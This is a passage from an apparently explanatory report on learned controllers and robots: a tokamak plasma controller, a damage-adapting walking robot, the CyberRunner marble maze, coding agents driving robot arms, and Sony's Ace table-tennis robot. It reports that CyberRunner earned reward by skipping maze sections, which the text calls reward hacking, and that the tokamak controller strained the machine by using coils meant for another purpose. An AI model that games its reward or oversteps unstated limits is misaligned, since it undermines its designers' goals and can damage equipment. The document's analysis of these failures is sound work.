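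Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from run to run and added delays and noise to the simulated equipment. They also penalised the policy for entering states where they knew the simulator was unreliable. According to Tracey's slides, deployment "mostly just worked", but only after the team had upgraded the simulator and revised the reward several times.

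### What the controllers did on the machine

A conventional controller started each discharge and then handed control to the network. In the first published test, the network had to raise the current, stretch the plasma, move it 10 centimetres vertically and shut it down safely. Degrave and colleagues aimed for errors below 5,000 amperes in the current and 2 centimetres in the shape, and the typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. Their method for reconstructing the plasma's edge is accurate only to about 1 centimetre, so the shape was about as close to the target as they could measure.

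They then tried harder shapes. One plasma was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, and without control a small vertical displacement would have grown about fourfold in a thousandth of a second. The network kept the plasma within 1.6 centimetres of the target shape. It also produced a shape proposed for ITER, the large international tokamak, while a beam of particles heated the plasma into H-mode, a state in which it retains energy better. The shape error was 1.4 centimetres. In a "snowflake", magnetic field lines cross at two points close together, which spreads the plasma's exhaust over several places on the wall. The network brought these points from 34 centimetres apart to 6.6.

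In the most unusual result, the network kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel together for 200 milliseconds. The researchers had asked for the droplets but let the network adjust their shapes as the current rose. They thought a conventional controller could probably have done the same with much more design work.

Two other behaviours came closer to a discovery. When the researchers asked one policy only to maintain the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Plasma physicists can easily explain why this helps. Some policies also drove the plasma current with a changing mixture of coils, although conventional designs usually use one group of coils for that and another for shaping the plasma. Degrave and colleagues mention both behaviours briefly and do not claim that either was new to physics.

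### The coils with another purpose

Among people who collect stories of surprising AI, the project is now best known for an episode that Riedmiller described on the TalkRL podcast but that the paper does not mention. The physicists in Lausanne had spent years on their own control system and doubted that a neural network could match it. They were amazed when an early controller kept the plasma stable for about two seconds. It used coils that "have a different purpose" than holding the plasma.

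This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller said a human engineer would never have used the coils this way, because the physicists knew it was a bad idea mechanically. The physicists were surprised that it worked, and asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team removed the coils from the controller's options and trained it again. Riedmiller describes a constraint against using the coils "in that way", which might have been less drastic. Either way, the new controller found another method that worked.

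Riedmiller also said that the episode gave the physicists an "interesting physical insight that they weren't aware of before". He did not say what the insight was or which coils were involved. Riedmiller was recalling work he led, so there is little reason to doubt that the episode happened. But without measurements or an account from the physicists, it is hard to tell how much they learned. They may have learned something new about how plasma responds to those coils, or only that the coils were strong enough for the job.

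People understood the solution well in most respects. The controller's commands were voltages sent to known coils, so the team could see what it was doing. Any coil that carries a current makes a magnetic field, whatever its intended purpose, and a magnetic field can push a plasma. The team could also explain the strain, at least in outline, because a magnetic field exerts a force on a coil that carries a current. The physicists could predict the danger as soon as they saw which coils the controller was using, but they had not predicted that anyone would try this approach or that it would succeed.

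The controller showed that a method the physicists had ruled out could hold a plasma. That may well have been new to them, but the method was not a better way to run the machine, and they still had a good reason to rule it out. Move 37, by contrast, showed that a rule taught by Go teachers was too strict.

The policy is harder to explain than the solution. An engineer can say what raising K₁ in a PID controller would do, but not what raising any one of the policy's about 266,000 adjustable numbers would do. Comparing the two methods, Tracey describes the relation between settings and performance as usually clear for the conventional controller, and lists "Black-box agent" for the learned one.

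### Limits that nobody wrote down

The simulator correctly predicted that the misused coils could hold the plasma, but it modelled the electric circuits and the plasma without calculating the strain on the machine's structure. This was not a typical simulation failure like the one in hide-and-seek, where agents pushed ramps through walls because the simulated physics was wrong.

Suppose a controller scores 100 points minus 1 for every millimetre of error. It scores 92 with the usual coils, which leave an error of 8 millimetres, and 95 with the extra coils, which leave 5. Training will favour the extra coils however much they strain the machine, because strain doesn't lower the score. If engineers subtract 10 points for the strain, the controller scores 85 with the extra coils, and training will favour the usual ones. Removing the extra coils from the controller's options has the same effect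 and is simpler, since nobody has to calculate the strain, but it rules out gentle uses that might have been safe.

Dharna and colleagues argue that experts leave out such limits because they seem too obvious to mention. An engineer designing a PID controller for TCV would choose the coils by hand and apply the limit automatically. A learned controller can use any coil it commands, so someone has to state the limit explicitly. Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward, to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible. That freedom let the controller find a method the physicists had not considered, but also strain their machine.

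Once engineers know about a hardware limit, they can usually train the policy to respect it. TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero. They also set limits on coil currents. They still advise a separate protection system on any machine that cannot tolerate a disruption, since training does not guarantee that the policy will avoid one.

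*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework for running several kinds of learned model on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. PACMAN has some built-in protection: it limits every command to a fixed range before sending it on, and sends nothing if two controllers' commands conflict. The range limits stop a network from setting the heating power too high, for example, but they would not necessarily catch a harmful combination of commands that are each within range. The Lausanne controller's mistake may have been of that kind.

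### Newer controllers

Learned controllers have since spread to other machines. Riedmiller said in 2023 that a researcher in Lausanne had already used one to produce a new plasma shape for an experiment. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on DIII-D of a network that read the magnetic sensors directly and controlled 18 shaping coils. The better controllers kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning could uncover "innovative solutions that might elude traditional approaches", but it does not report any.

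In one of Subbotin and colleagues' discharges, an earlier controller missed its target. It produced 15 percent less total current in the coils, but this was not evidence of an efficient new strategy, because the plasma was also under higher pressure than in the reference discharge and swelled until its outer edge came much closer to the wall. The researchers improved the results by changing how they represented the plasma's temperature and density in training.

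The reduction in control effort on EXL-50U is more convincing. Xing and colleagues had a learned controller take over control of the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges. In the seven they analysed in detail, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the PID controller's, and it worked the coils less hard. This is a useful improvement at a familiar task. They report the reduced effort as a measure of performance and do not say that the network had found a principle engineers lacked.

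The PACMAN framework has run a reinforcement learning controller that adjusts heating to follow a pressure target and create regions where the plasma holds heat especially well. Physicists already knew about these regions and set the controller to produce them. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the framework has been published in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, but its main advance is getting different models to work on one machine.

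*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a policy that has so far been tested only in simulation. It controls the energy stored in an ITER-sized plasma and the plasma's safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and affects stability. The researchers added a false offset to the policy's energy reading while keeping the target the same, and the policy adjusted the machine to bring the false reading back towards the target. This showed that it was responding to measurements and had not just memorised a sequence of commands for each target. Such tests can explain part of a policy's behaviour without interpreting the numbers inside the network.

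None of this newer work reports a control strategy that was new to physicists, but that is only weak evidence that the controllers have not found one. The researchers mostly measured how closely a plasma followed its target. A strange but successful pattern of coil voltages would score the same as an ordinary one. To find a new strategy, physicists would have to examine the commands themselves, as the Lausanne team evidently did when its machine came under strain. Egemen Kolemen, who leads related work at Princeton, expressed the hope in NEI Magazine's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* that studying AI models in more detail may let them "teach us too".

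Physicists also do not fully understand the plasma itself. Rothstein and colleagues trained a network to predict sudden bursts at the plasma's edge in a regime that is normally free of them. Nobody yet understands these bursts well enough to write a simple predictive model, so the team used data from more than a decade of experiments. The network typically gives about a tenth of a second's warning but does not explain why the bursts happen. Fusion researchers worked without a full understanding of the plasma long before they had neural networks. They discovered H-mode in 1982 and have relied on it ever since, but according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), they have only now found a reliable way to predict how much heating is needed to reach it.

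## Robots that learn by trial in the real world

The reactor allowed only a few tries a day, so the Lausanne team trained its controller in simulation. Robots are easier to run, and some have done part or all of their searching on real hardware. These include a walking robot that recovers from injuries, a machine that plays a marble maze, and a pair of robot arms that run programs written by AI agents. Their solutions are much easier to explain than Thompson's circuit, probably in part because real trials are hard to run.

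### Learning to limp

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to keep a damaged robot walking without first working out what was broken. The robot had six legs and 18 motors. Its gait depended on 36 numbers, which set how far the joints swung, when they moved and how long they stayed raised.

The researchers began with an evolutionary search in a simulator. Like the later search that found the humanoid's hip gait, it sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest of each kind. Each foot's contact time was rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so six feet allowed 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search found gaits for about 13,000 of them in 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer. This produced a map of gaits with a predicted speed for each.

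The team then damaged the real robot by shortening a leg, cutting the power to one, or removing one or two. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured how far it walked in five seconds, and corrected its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, the correction is roughly

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait it tried)

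where similarity runs from 1 for the same gait down to 0 for a very different one. Suppose the map gives gait A a speed of 0.40 metres per second, B 0.38 and C 0.30. The robot tries A and manages only 0.10. B uses the legs in a fairly similar way, with a similarity of 0.5, so its prediction falls to 0.38 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.23. C is so different that its prediction stays at 0.30, and the robot tries it next. If C reaches 0.28, the robot stops searching, because it accepts any gait that is at least 90 percent as fast as the best prediction left in the map.

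Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The standard gait, in which three legs lift while the other three push, reached at most 0.05 metres per second on the damaged robot. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, and the top of that range matches the standard gait on a healthy robot. On the healthy robot, the method found gaits about 30 percent faster than the standard one.

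Nobody had designed these limps, but they are easy to understand. When the robot lost its middle left leg, most of the gaits that were still fast hardly used that leg. The robot had no information about which leg was missing, only a list of gaits that had turned out slower than expected.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search, describes a strange gait in the map. Here too the team thought no gait could keep every foot off the ground, but the search found one. The researchers were puzzled until they watched the video, which showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

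On the real robot, this elbow walk might have scored zero even if it worked well. The robot measured distance with a camera on top of its body, and when damage made it flip over, the readings could be wrong by several metres in either direction. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

The same collection describes an odd way of moving that evolved on real robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel to steer the robot towards the lamp. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in loops that gradually carried them to it. After analysing the spinning, which looked wasteful, the researchers could explain why it suited these robots better than the solution they had in mind. It still worked at high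 motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

### CyberRunner and the marble maze

In the BRIO labyrinth game, a player turns two knobs to tilt a wooden board and steer a steel ball past dozens of holes. In *Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, Bi and D'Andrea (2023) replaced the knobs with motors and mounted a camera above the board. Their robot, CyberRunner, learned entirely on the real game.

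Its reward was progress along the path printed on the board. Fifty-five times a second, the program found the point on the path nearest to the ball and gave the robot

reward = distance along the path now − distance along the path a moment ago

CyberRunner used model-based reinforcement learning, in which it trained a network, called a world model, on recordings of the ball's movements to predict how the ball would respond to each turn of the motors. The program then practised on runs simulated by this model while the real ball kept rolling. The researchers also flipped the recordings left to right and top to bottom, so that the program could learn from four versions of the maze.

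After CyberRunner had played for 5.05 hours, Bi and D'Andrea ran its policy 50 times. It finished the maze in 76 percent of the runs, in an average of 15.73 seconds, while the fastest recorded human time was 15.95 seconds. The Next Web's *AI beats humans for the first time in physical skill game* (2023) reports a later result, in which CyberRunner finished in 14.48 seconds after 6.06 hours of practice. That was about 6 percent faster than the record of 15.41 seconds set by Lars Göran Danielsson, who had played since 1988.

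A human record is one person's best run, so beating it on average is impressive. But CyberRunner's average of 15.73 seconds leaves out the quarter of its runs that failed. An older controller, built from equations without any learning, reportedly finished the same maze just as often, 75 percent of the time. CyberRunner's advantage was therefore its speed, though the older controller's times are unknown.

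A later controller from the same laboratory helps to explain the speed. Gaber, Bi and D'Andrea (2024), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, started from the physics of a ball on a tilted plate, which for small angles is

acceleration ≈ (5/7) × gravity × tilt

A tilt of one degree accelerates the ball by about 12 centimetres per second every second. The equation doesn't cover collisions with walls, so the controller planned routes that avoided them. The strings that tilt the board also slip, and the wood is uneven. The researchers measured the unevenness over several runs and corrected for it, but the controller still finished only 28 percent of its attempts. Most of its trouble came when the ball touched a wall.

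CyberRunner deliberately bounced the ball off the walls to change its direction quickly. Its world model had learned how the ball bounces from experience, so nobody had to write an equation for it. CyberRunner also saved time by steering very close to the holes, which caused some of its failures. Expert players may well have used the walls already, so bouncing is not clearly a new idea, but it was a useful option that Gaber and colleagues' equations had excluded.

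CyberRunner also found that it could skip parts of the maze. The path winds back and forth, so two points can be close together on the board but far apart along the path. If the ball crosses from 60 centimetres along the path to a neighbouring section at 110, the robot instantly earns as much reward as it would for rolling the ball 50 centimetres past the holes. Bi and D'Andrea had to forbid this by making any skip end the run, as falling into a hole does, so that the robot could earn nothing more.

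The shortcuts are plain reward hacking and need no further explanation. Unlike the ramps that went through walls in hide-and-seek, they were physically possible.

### Agents that write robot programs

In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents instead write a program for the robot, run it, study what went wrong and revise it. A "researcher" agent chooses what to try, and an "engineer" agent writes the code and tests it on a pair of robot arms. The agents improve the code and a shared collection of notes and reusable routines, while the language models they run on, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not change.

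The eight tasks were stacking five blocks, putting eight disks on a peg in order of size, playing tic-tac-toe, folding a towel, pushing a T-shaped object to a target, sorting blocks by colour, collecting blocks in a bowl, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. The agents could read the cameras and send basic commands to the arms, but they had to work out the calibration and write the controllers themselves. They first succeeded at the bowl task after 1.5 hours and at the T-shaped object task after 45 hours.

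For seven of the tasks, the agents produced programs that run without a language model. These programs succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of recorded attempts, but the counts combine many versions of each program and don't measure the final version's reliability. After ten days, the agents had no program that could plug in the Ethernet cable without a language model. When GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the steps, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts.

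Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.1 percent over all eight tasks. This figure must include Ethernet attempts in which the model helped, because seven perfect scores and a zero would average only 87.5 percent. They also report an average of about 84 percent on a set of simulated tasks in five equally weighted groups. If their scores for three of the groups, 41, 74 and 56 percent, are correct, that average could be no higher than 74 percent, even with perfect scores in the other two.

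The agents kept improving their programs after the first success. The time to stack and unstack the blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the average sideways error, estimated from camera images, fell from 2.69 to 0.44 millimetres. In tic-tac-toe, one revision replaced a series of short movements through the air with a single direct one, which saved about 37 seconds per game. A human engineer might have made the same changes.

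The agent came closest to inventing something in the disk task. Some disks lay where the gripper had trouble grasping them, and nobody was available to help, so the agent developed a way of pushing them to where the gripper could reach them. The method was new to the agent, but its purpose is obvious, and people do something similar when they slide a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up. The agent later reused the method in tic-tac-toe, which shows that it had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements for one peg and eight disks.

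The agent might never have learned to push the disks if someone had been there to move them. Wang and colleagues conclude that human help affects which skills agents acquire, and that reports of self-improving robots should include what people contributed.

The agents were good at refining a method, but they could spend a long time refining the wrong one and sometimes needed a person's help. In one episode, the software wrongly reported that the robot was touching something, and the agent kept planning routes around the imaginary contact until a person stepped in. In a simulated picking task, the agent made better progress after someone suggested SigLIP, an image-recognition model it had not considered.

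The agents overcame other stalls without human help. In three of the physical tasks, the researcher agent reviewed a series of failures and told the engineer agent to change its approach, and the next trial succeeded. Only seven trials were recorded after these changes, all successful, and the agents might have solved the problems anyway with more time.

### Reading a gait, a network and a program

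The walking robot's 36 numbers all have a physical meaning, and anyone can watch the gait they produce. The robot's speed is harder to predict from the numbers alone, because it depends on how the feet grip and how the robot's weight shifts. But a person who sees that a gait hardly uses the left middle leg can predict that the gait will still work if the robot loses that leg, and will work less well if it loses one on the right.

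CyberRunner's network has far more numbers, and none of them has an obvious meaning. In AI Tinkerers' *CyberRunner*, a talk about the project, a team member said the model has about 70 million. An engineer who sees the ball bounce off a wall can explain the solution by saying why the bounce saves time. Explaining the policy would mean saying why the network turned a motor by a certain amount at that moment, and whether that turn compensated for a bump in the wood. Gaber and colleagues' controller stores the bumps as a map that anyone can look at. It performed much worse than CyberRunner, but the older controller's 75 percent success rate suggests that readability was not the cause.

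The agents' programs come with an unusually good record of why they changed. During one tic-tac-toe test, the program rejected a move because the nearest ring seemed to be 80.6 millimetres from its target, when the limit was 25. The engineer agent opened the photograph and saw five red rings. The program had counted only four because it had treated two touching rings as one. The agent added a rule that splits a shape in two if it contains exactly two large holes. On the same photograph, the new program found all five rings and measured an error of 5.7 millimetres. A reader can follow this repair and guess when it will fail, for example when three rings touch.

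Some of these programs use neural networks to recognise objects, and those networks are no easier to understand than CyberRunner's. But they do a limited job, and an engineer can check their output before the robot acts on it. When the towel program kept closing its gripper on empty air, the logs showed that its stored height for the table was 25 to 35 millimetres too high, so nobody had to look inside a network to find the fault.

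### What a real trial costs

One trial on the walking robot took about eight seconds. At that rate, the 40 million simulated trials that built its map would have taken ten years without a break, longer than the robot would have lasted. Cully and colleagues also used simulation to compare versions of their method, because the comparison would have taken months on the real robot and repeatedly worn it out or broken it. They also tested the method on a robotic arm, which was unlikely to be damaged by hitting itself once, though hundreds of such collisions could wear out its gears.

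Someone also has to reset the experiment. Bi and D'Andrea put CyberRunner's ball back by hand after every run during its five hours of training, and later built a track that returns it automatically. They report one training run on the real board, so it is unclear whether a second robot would have discovered the same bounces and shortcuts. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they did 48 runs in simulation, which would have taken about 240 hours of play on the real board.

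The PyRUA-REAL agents also spent time thinking and checking between trials. At one stage, another agent reviewed every program before it reached the robot, and the typical wait between a result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes without the reviewer. The agents failed to get a disk onto the peg in 45 hours with review, then succeeded within three hours of testing directly, although they may have benefited from what they had learned earlier.

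Slow or damaging trials make it hard for a search to find rare solutions. If one candidate in a million does something extraordinary, a random search of 40 million will probably find about 40 of them, while a search of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of finding any. Thompson's circuit search could run about 250,000 physical trials because they were quick and didn't harm the chip. The walking robot could in principle run as many trials in 23 days, but it would break long before then. Even the fastest version of the disk program needed about 13 minutes to put the disks on the peg and take them off again, so 250,000 rounds would take more than six years.

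All three teams replaced most of the real trials with a substitute that limits what the robot can discover. A robot that starts from a map can only choose gaits in it. For two of the 14 kinds of damage to the robotic arm, the solutions that worked were outside the map, and the arm reached its target in only 60 and 80 percent of runs. A world model is least reliable about situations the ball has never been in, and a very strange strategy would put the ball in such situations. Language models start with much human knowledge, which reduces the number of trials needed but also biases the models towards methods that people already use.

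Another option is to use more machines. *Man versus machine* (Davies, 2023) quotes D'Andrea as hoping that thousands of CyberRunners will one day learn in parallel. Each costs less than 200 dollars. A thousand of them could collect 5,000 hours of experience in an afternoon, and might find something that a single board would almost certainly miss.

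## A table tennis robot against professional players

A table tennis opponent changes the speed, spin and placement of each ball and keeps looking for shots that the other player handles badly, whereas the marble maze that CyberRunner solved was the same on every run. Ace, a robot built by Sony's research division Sony AI, has beaten professional players, which makes it the closest physical counterpart to AlphaGo. Peter Dürr and colleagues introduced Ace in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 and summarised in Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026).

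### Reading the ball

Spin makes a ball curve in the air and bounce off the table at an odd angle. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that designers of earlier robots avoided this problem by using ball launchers, restricting movement or ignoring spin. Ace uses standard equipment and plays people who may hit any shot.

In expert play, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times per second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Nine cameras around the table photograph it 200 times a second to find its position. Three other sensors measure its spin by following markings on the ball, such as its printed logo. Each has a telephoto lens and moving mirrors that keep the ball in view. The pixels in these sensors respond only to changes in brightness, so the sensors can follow a logo that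 would blur in an ordinary photograph.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives Ace's total delay as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite human players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during a human's. The table is 2.74 metres long, so a person who waited to see where a very fast shot was going would often react too late. Good players start earlier, by guessing the shot from the opponent's body and racket.

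The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Dürr told Dunham (2026) that competitive shots need at least eight: three for the racket's position, two for its angle, and three for the speed and strength of the shot. A cup on the arm holds the ball so that Ace can toss it and serve with the same arm.

### Training with a critic that sees more

Ace learned to rally through reinforcement learning in simulation, and its policy then worked on the robot without further training. The simulated balls were based on shots recorded from human play, but Ace had to find its own way to return them instead of copying human strokes.

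The training used two neural networks, a policy and a critic. The policy chose the movements, and the critic estimated how much reward each movement would lead to. Training shifted the policy towards movements that the critic rated highly. The policy received only imperfect readings like those from real cameras, while the critic received the ball's exact position and spin, which a simulator always has.

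Suppose the ball is 12 centimetres from the table's centre line, and three quick readings put it at 11, 10 and 15. A policy that aims at the latest reading misses by 3 centimetres, while one that averages all three aims at the correct position. The critic is given the ball's true position, so it rates the second swing higher, and the policy gradually learns to combine readings without being told how. The critic is not used during matches. Dürr had not expected the method to work on a physical robot, and said that the result "totally blew my mind".

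Before each shot, a separate layer picks a skill for the policy to carry out. In the 2025 version, the skills came from different networks. A single network now has nine skills, one for each combination of direction (left, middle or right) and spin setting (backspin, topspin or one that Sony calls "free"). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) says Ace samples from these skills during a match to make its play more varied and harder to predict.

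The team used an evolutionary search to find simulated serving motions with high speed and spin, then tried the best ones on the real robot and discarded those that failed. In 2026 they replaced this with a search that also favoured unfamiliar serves and tested each one in simulation with many slightly different tosses. Varying the simulator this way, as in domain randomization, meant that far fewer serves failed on the robot.

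The simulator also had errors that only showed up against stronger opponents. When players began to hit harder smashes, the team found that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, so Ace's shots would land on the table in simulation but fly too far in reality. The researchers corrected the physics using data from each round of matches, so Ace's ability to beat professionals came partly from playing against them.

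### From elite players to professionals

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who had each competed for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It won three of the five best-of-three matches and seven of the 13 games. It then lost best-of-five matches to two players from Japan's professional league, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one game out of seven. Licensed umpires officiated the matches.

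Ace won without hitting harder than its opponents. JST's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) reports that Ace's fastest shot reached 16.4 metres per second, while it returned shots of up to 19.6. Sony AI (2026) says that Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs. Ace also returned more than 75 percent of balls across a range of spins up to 450 radians per second (about 72 revolutions per second), which is less than half the fastest spin in expert play.

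In December 2025 Ace beat two more elite players and the professional Mayuka Taira but lost to another professional. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals, none of whom had faced it before.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Outside umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | No | 100% |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | No | 75% |
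| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | No | 0% |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | Yes | 100% |

The best of these results are Ace's wins over Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world, and Miu Hirano, then ranked 31st, who has two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event. Both matches had outside umpires. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her estimate for the men's ranking looks generous, because Ace lost to a man who had never ranked above 296th and only broke even with one who had peaked at 211th.

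The players may also have been at a disadvantage because they were facing Ace for the first time, and professionals are good at adapting to an opponent. Shiomi is the only player listed in the table who came back for another session, and she did worse in it, though Ace may have improved in the three weeks between.

Other table tennis robots are well behind. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that elite players had beaten Google DeepMind's robot less than two years earlier. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing added table tennis in August 2026, and Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that 12 teams entered. They played each other, not professionals. A humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in a demonstration at the opening ceremony, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies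 with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

### The shot that Nakamura thought impossible

Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, watched Ace hit a shot and said nobody else could have played it and that he "didn't think it was possible". GB News' *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'* describes Ace meeting the ball early and putting backspin on it in a way Nakamura had never seen. The article says experts had considered the shot physically impossible, which is a stronger claim than Nakamura's. He was one expert reacting to one shot, so his surprise is only weak evidence that nobody had played it before.

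Ace's short delay may explain why it could play the shot. A ball that leaves the table at 10 metres per second travels half a metre in 50 milliseconds, and within that time Ace can see how the ball bounced and adjust its racket. A person needs more than four times as long, so they have to choose the racket angle before the bounce and hope the ball comes up as expected. Backspin makes the shot harder because the racket has to brush under the ball at the correct angle.

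The shot may also have come from Ace's tendency to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do. Dürr says Ace tends to do this even when it would do better to move back and wait. The habit "just emerged" from training, he says, and the team doesn't particularly like it because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. They expect Ace's timing to become more like a human's once its training explores more alternatives. If they are right, Ace hits early partly because its training stopped exploring too soon, although hitting early can still produce an excellent shot.

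A reward that the team added for the 2026 matches may already discourage it. As the balls in training got faster, Ace had less time to react, so the team rewarded it for getting into position early. Roughly, the extra reward was proportional to

dexterity at contact × time from bounce to hit / distance the base moves in that time

where dexterity means how freely the arm can move the racket. Suppose Ace hits the ball a tenth of a second after the bounce. If its base moves 5 centimetres in that time, it earns four times as much as if it moves 20, so it learns to arrive before the ball. But it also earns twice as much if it can wait two tenths of a second, and this pushes it away from very early shots like the one that impressed Nakamura.

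Nakamura added that, since the shot had turned out to be possible, "there is a possibility that a human could do it too". ScienceAlert takes this to suggest that robots like Ace could teach people new techniques. Move 37 was easier to adopt in one respect, because anyone who has the idea can put a stone on the fifth line. A player copying Ace's shot also needs the timing. Practice might be enough if the player can predict the bounce well enough from the opponent's stroke, but it won't be if the shot depends on seeing the bounce first. Having players try the shot against balls with predictable and unpredictable spin would show which is the case.

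People can explain roughly why the shot works and why it is hard, but they cannot say how the numbers inside Ace's neural network produced that swing, and a player would not need to know.

### Strategy, or better eyes?

Ace has 12 sensors around the court and reacts about eleven times faster than its opponents. AlphaGo had no such advantage over Lee Sedol, because both saw the same board and AlphaGo could win only by choosing better moves. In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, said he did not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed" and used "sledgehammer techniques". He said a human with two eyes had little chance against so many cameras.

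Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, replies to this kind of criticism that a superhuman table tennis robot is easy to build, because a machine could suck in the ball and fire it back too fast for anyone to return. His team tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win by playing the game. This is a fair defence of the arm's design, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the cameras, because Sony did not similarly try to limit what Ace could see or how quickly it could respond.

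Sony's chief scientist, Peter Stone, divides the game into skill (moving the joints to produce a good shot), tactics (choosing placement and pace within a rally) and strategy (planning over a whole match). He says that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill and that tactics and strategy still have room to improve. The upgrades that took Ace from losing to professionals to beating them fit this description, since none of those the team lists added planning over a match. The team doubled the size of the policy network, made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter, fitted stronger motors, cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, improved the physics, and gave Ace more varied serves.

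Ace's opponents nevertheless found it hard to outthink. Taira told Sony that it was very hard to predict and showed no emotion, so she could not sense which shots it had trouble with. Hirano said that against a person, she might serve short until the opponent expects it and then serve long, or attack harder when the opponent looks discouraged. Ace gave her no such reactions to exploit, and after a mistake "it just resets".

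Some of this requires no planning by Ace. If it chose among its nine skills with equal probability, an opponent trying to guess the next one would be right one time in nine, however long they had studied it. Mixing shots is a sensible tactic that people find hard to use without falling into patterns. But it is much simpler than setting up an opponent over several points, and Taira may have been looking for a plan that did not exist.

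Hirano also noticed that Ace gets to the ball early, stops, and only then swings, which hides the direction of the shot. She said the strongest human players do this too, and that parts of Ace's style were useful to learn from. The reward for early positioning probably encouraged the habit. In this case, a player can explain why the behaviour works and could use it, though top players already knew the idea.

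Players could also describe Ace's weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has beaten Ace and lost to it, found that when he served with complicated spin, Ace returned complicated spin. When he used a knuckle serve, which has very little spin, the return was simpler and he could attack it. Walia adds that professionals exploited the 2025 version's limited reach and speed and its trouble with deceptive shots. Hirano expected men with stronger serves or more power to break through Ace's defence, and the table's results against men are consistent with that.

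The evidence suggests that Ace succeeds mainly because it senses accurately, reacts quickly and hits consistent shots, and that its unpredictability also helps. It does not have every physical advantage, since it cannot yet match the spin of the best professionals. Researchers could better estimate how much its success depends on speed by adding increasing delays to its camera data and finding the delay at which it starts to lose.

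### The drone racer Swift

A similar contest had taken place in drone racing three years earlier. In this sport, pilots steer drones through a course of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel, described Swift, a drone that flew itself using one onboard camera and a motion sensor. The team trained its policy in simulation, after correcting the simulator with data from real flights.

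Swift raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with the opponent or a gate, and it lost the other two because it was slower.

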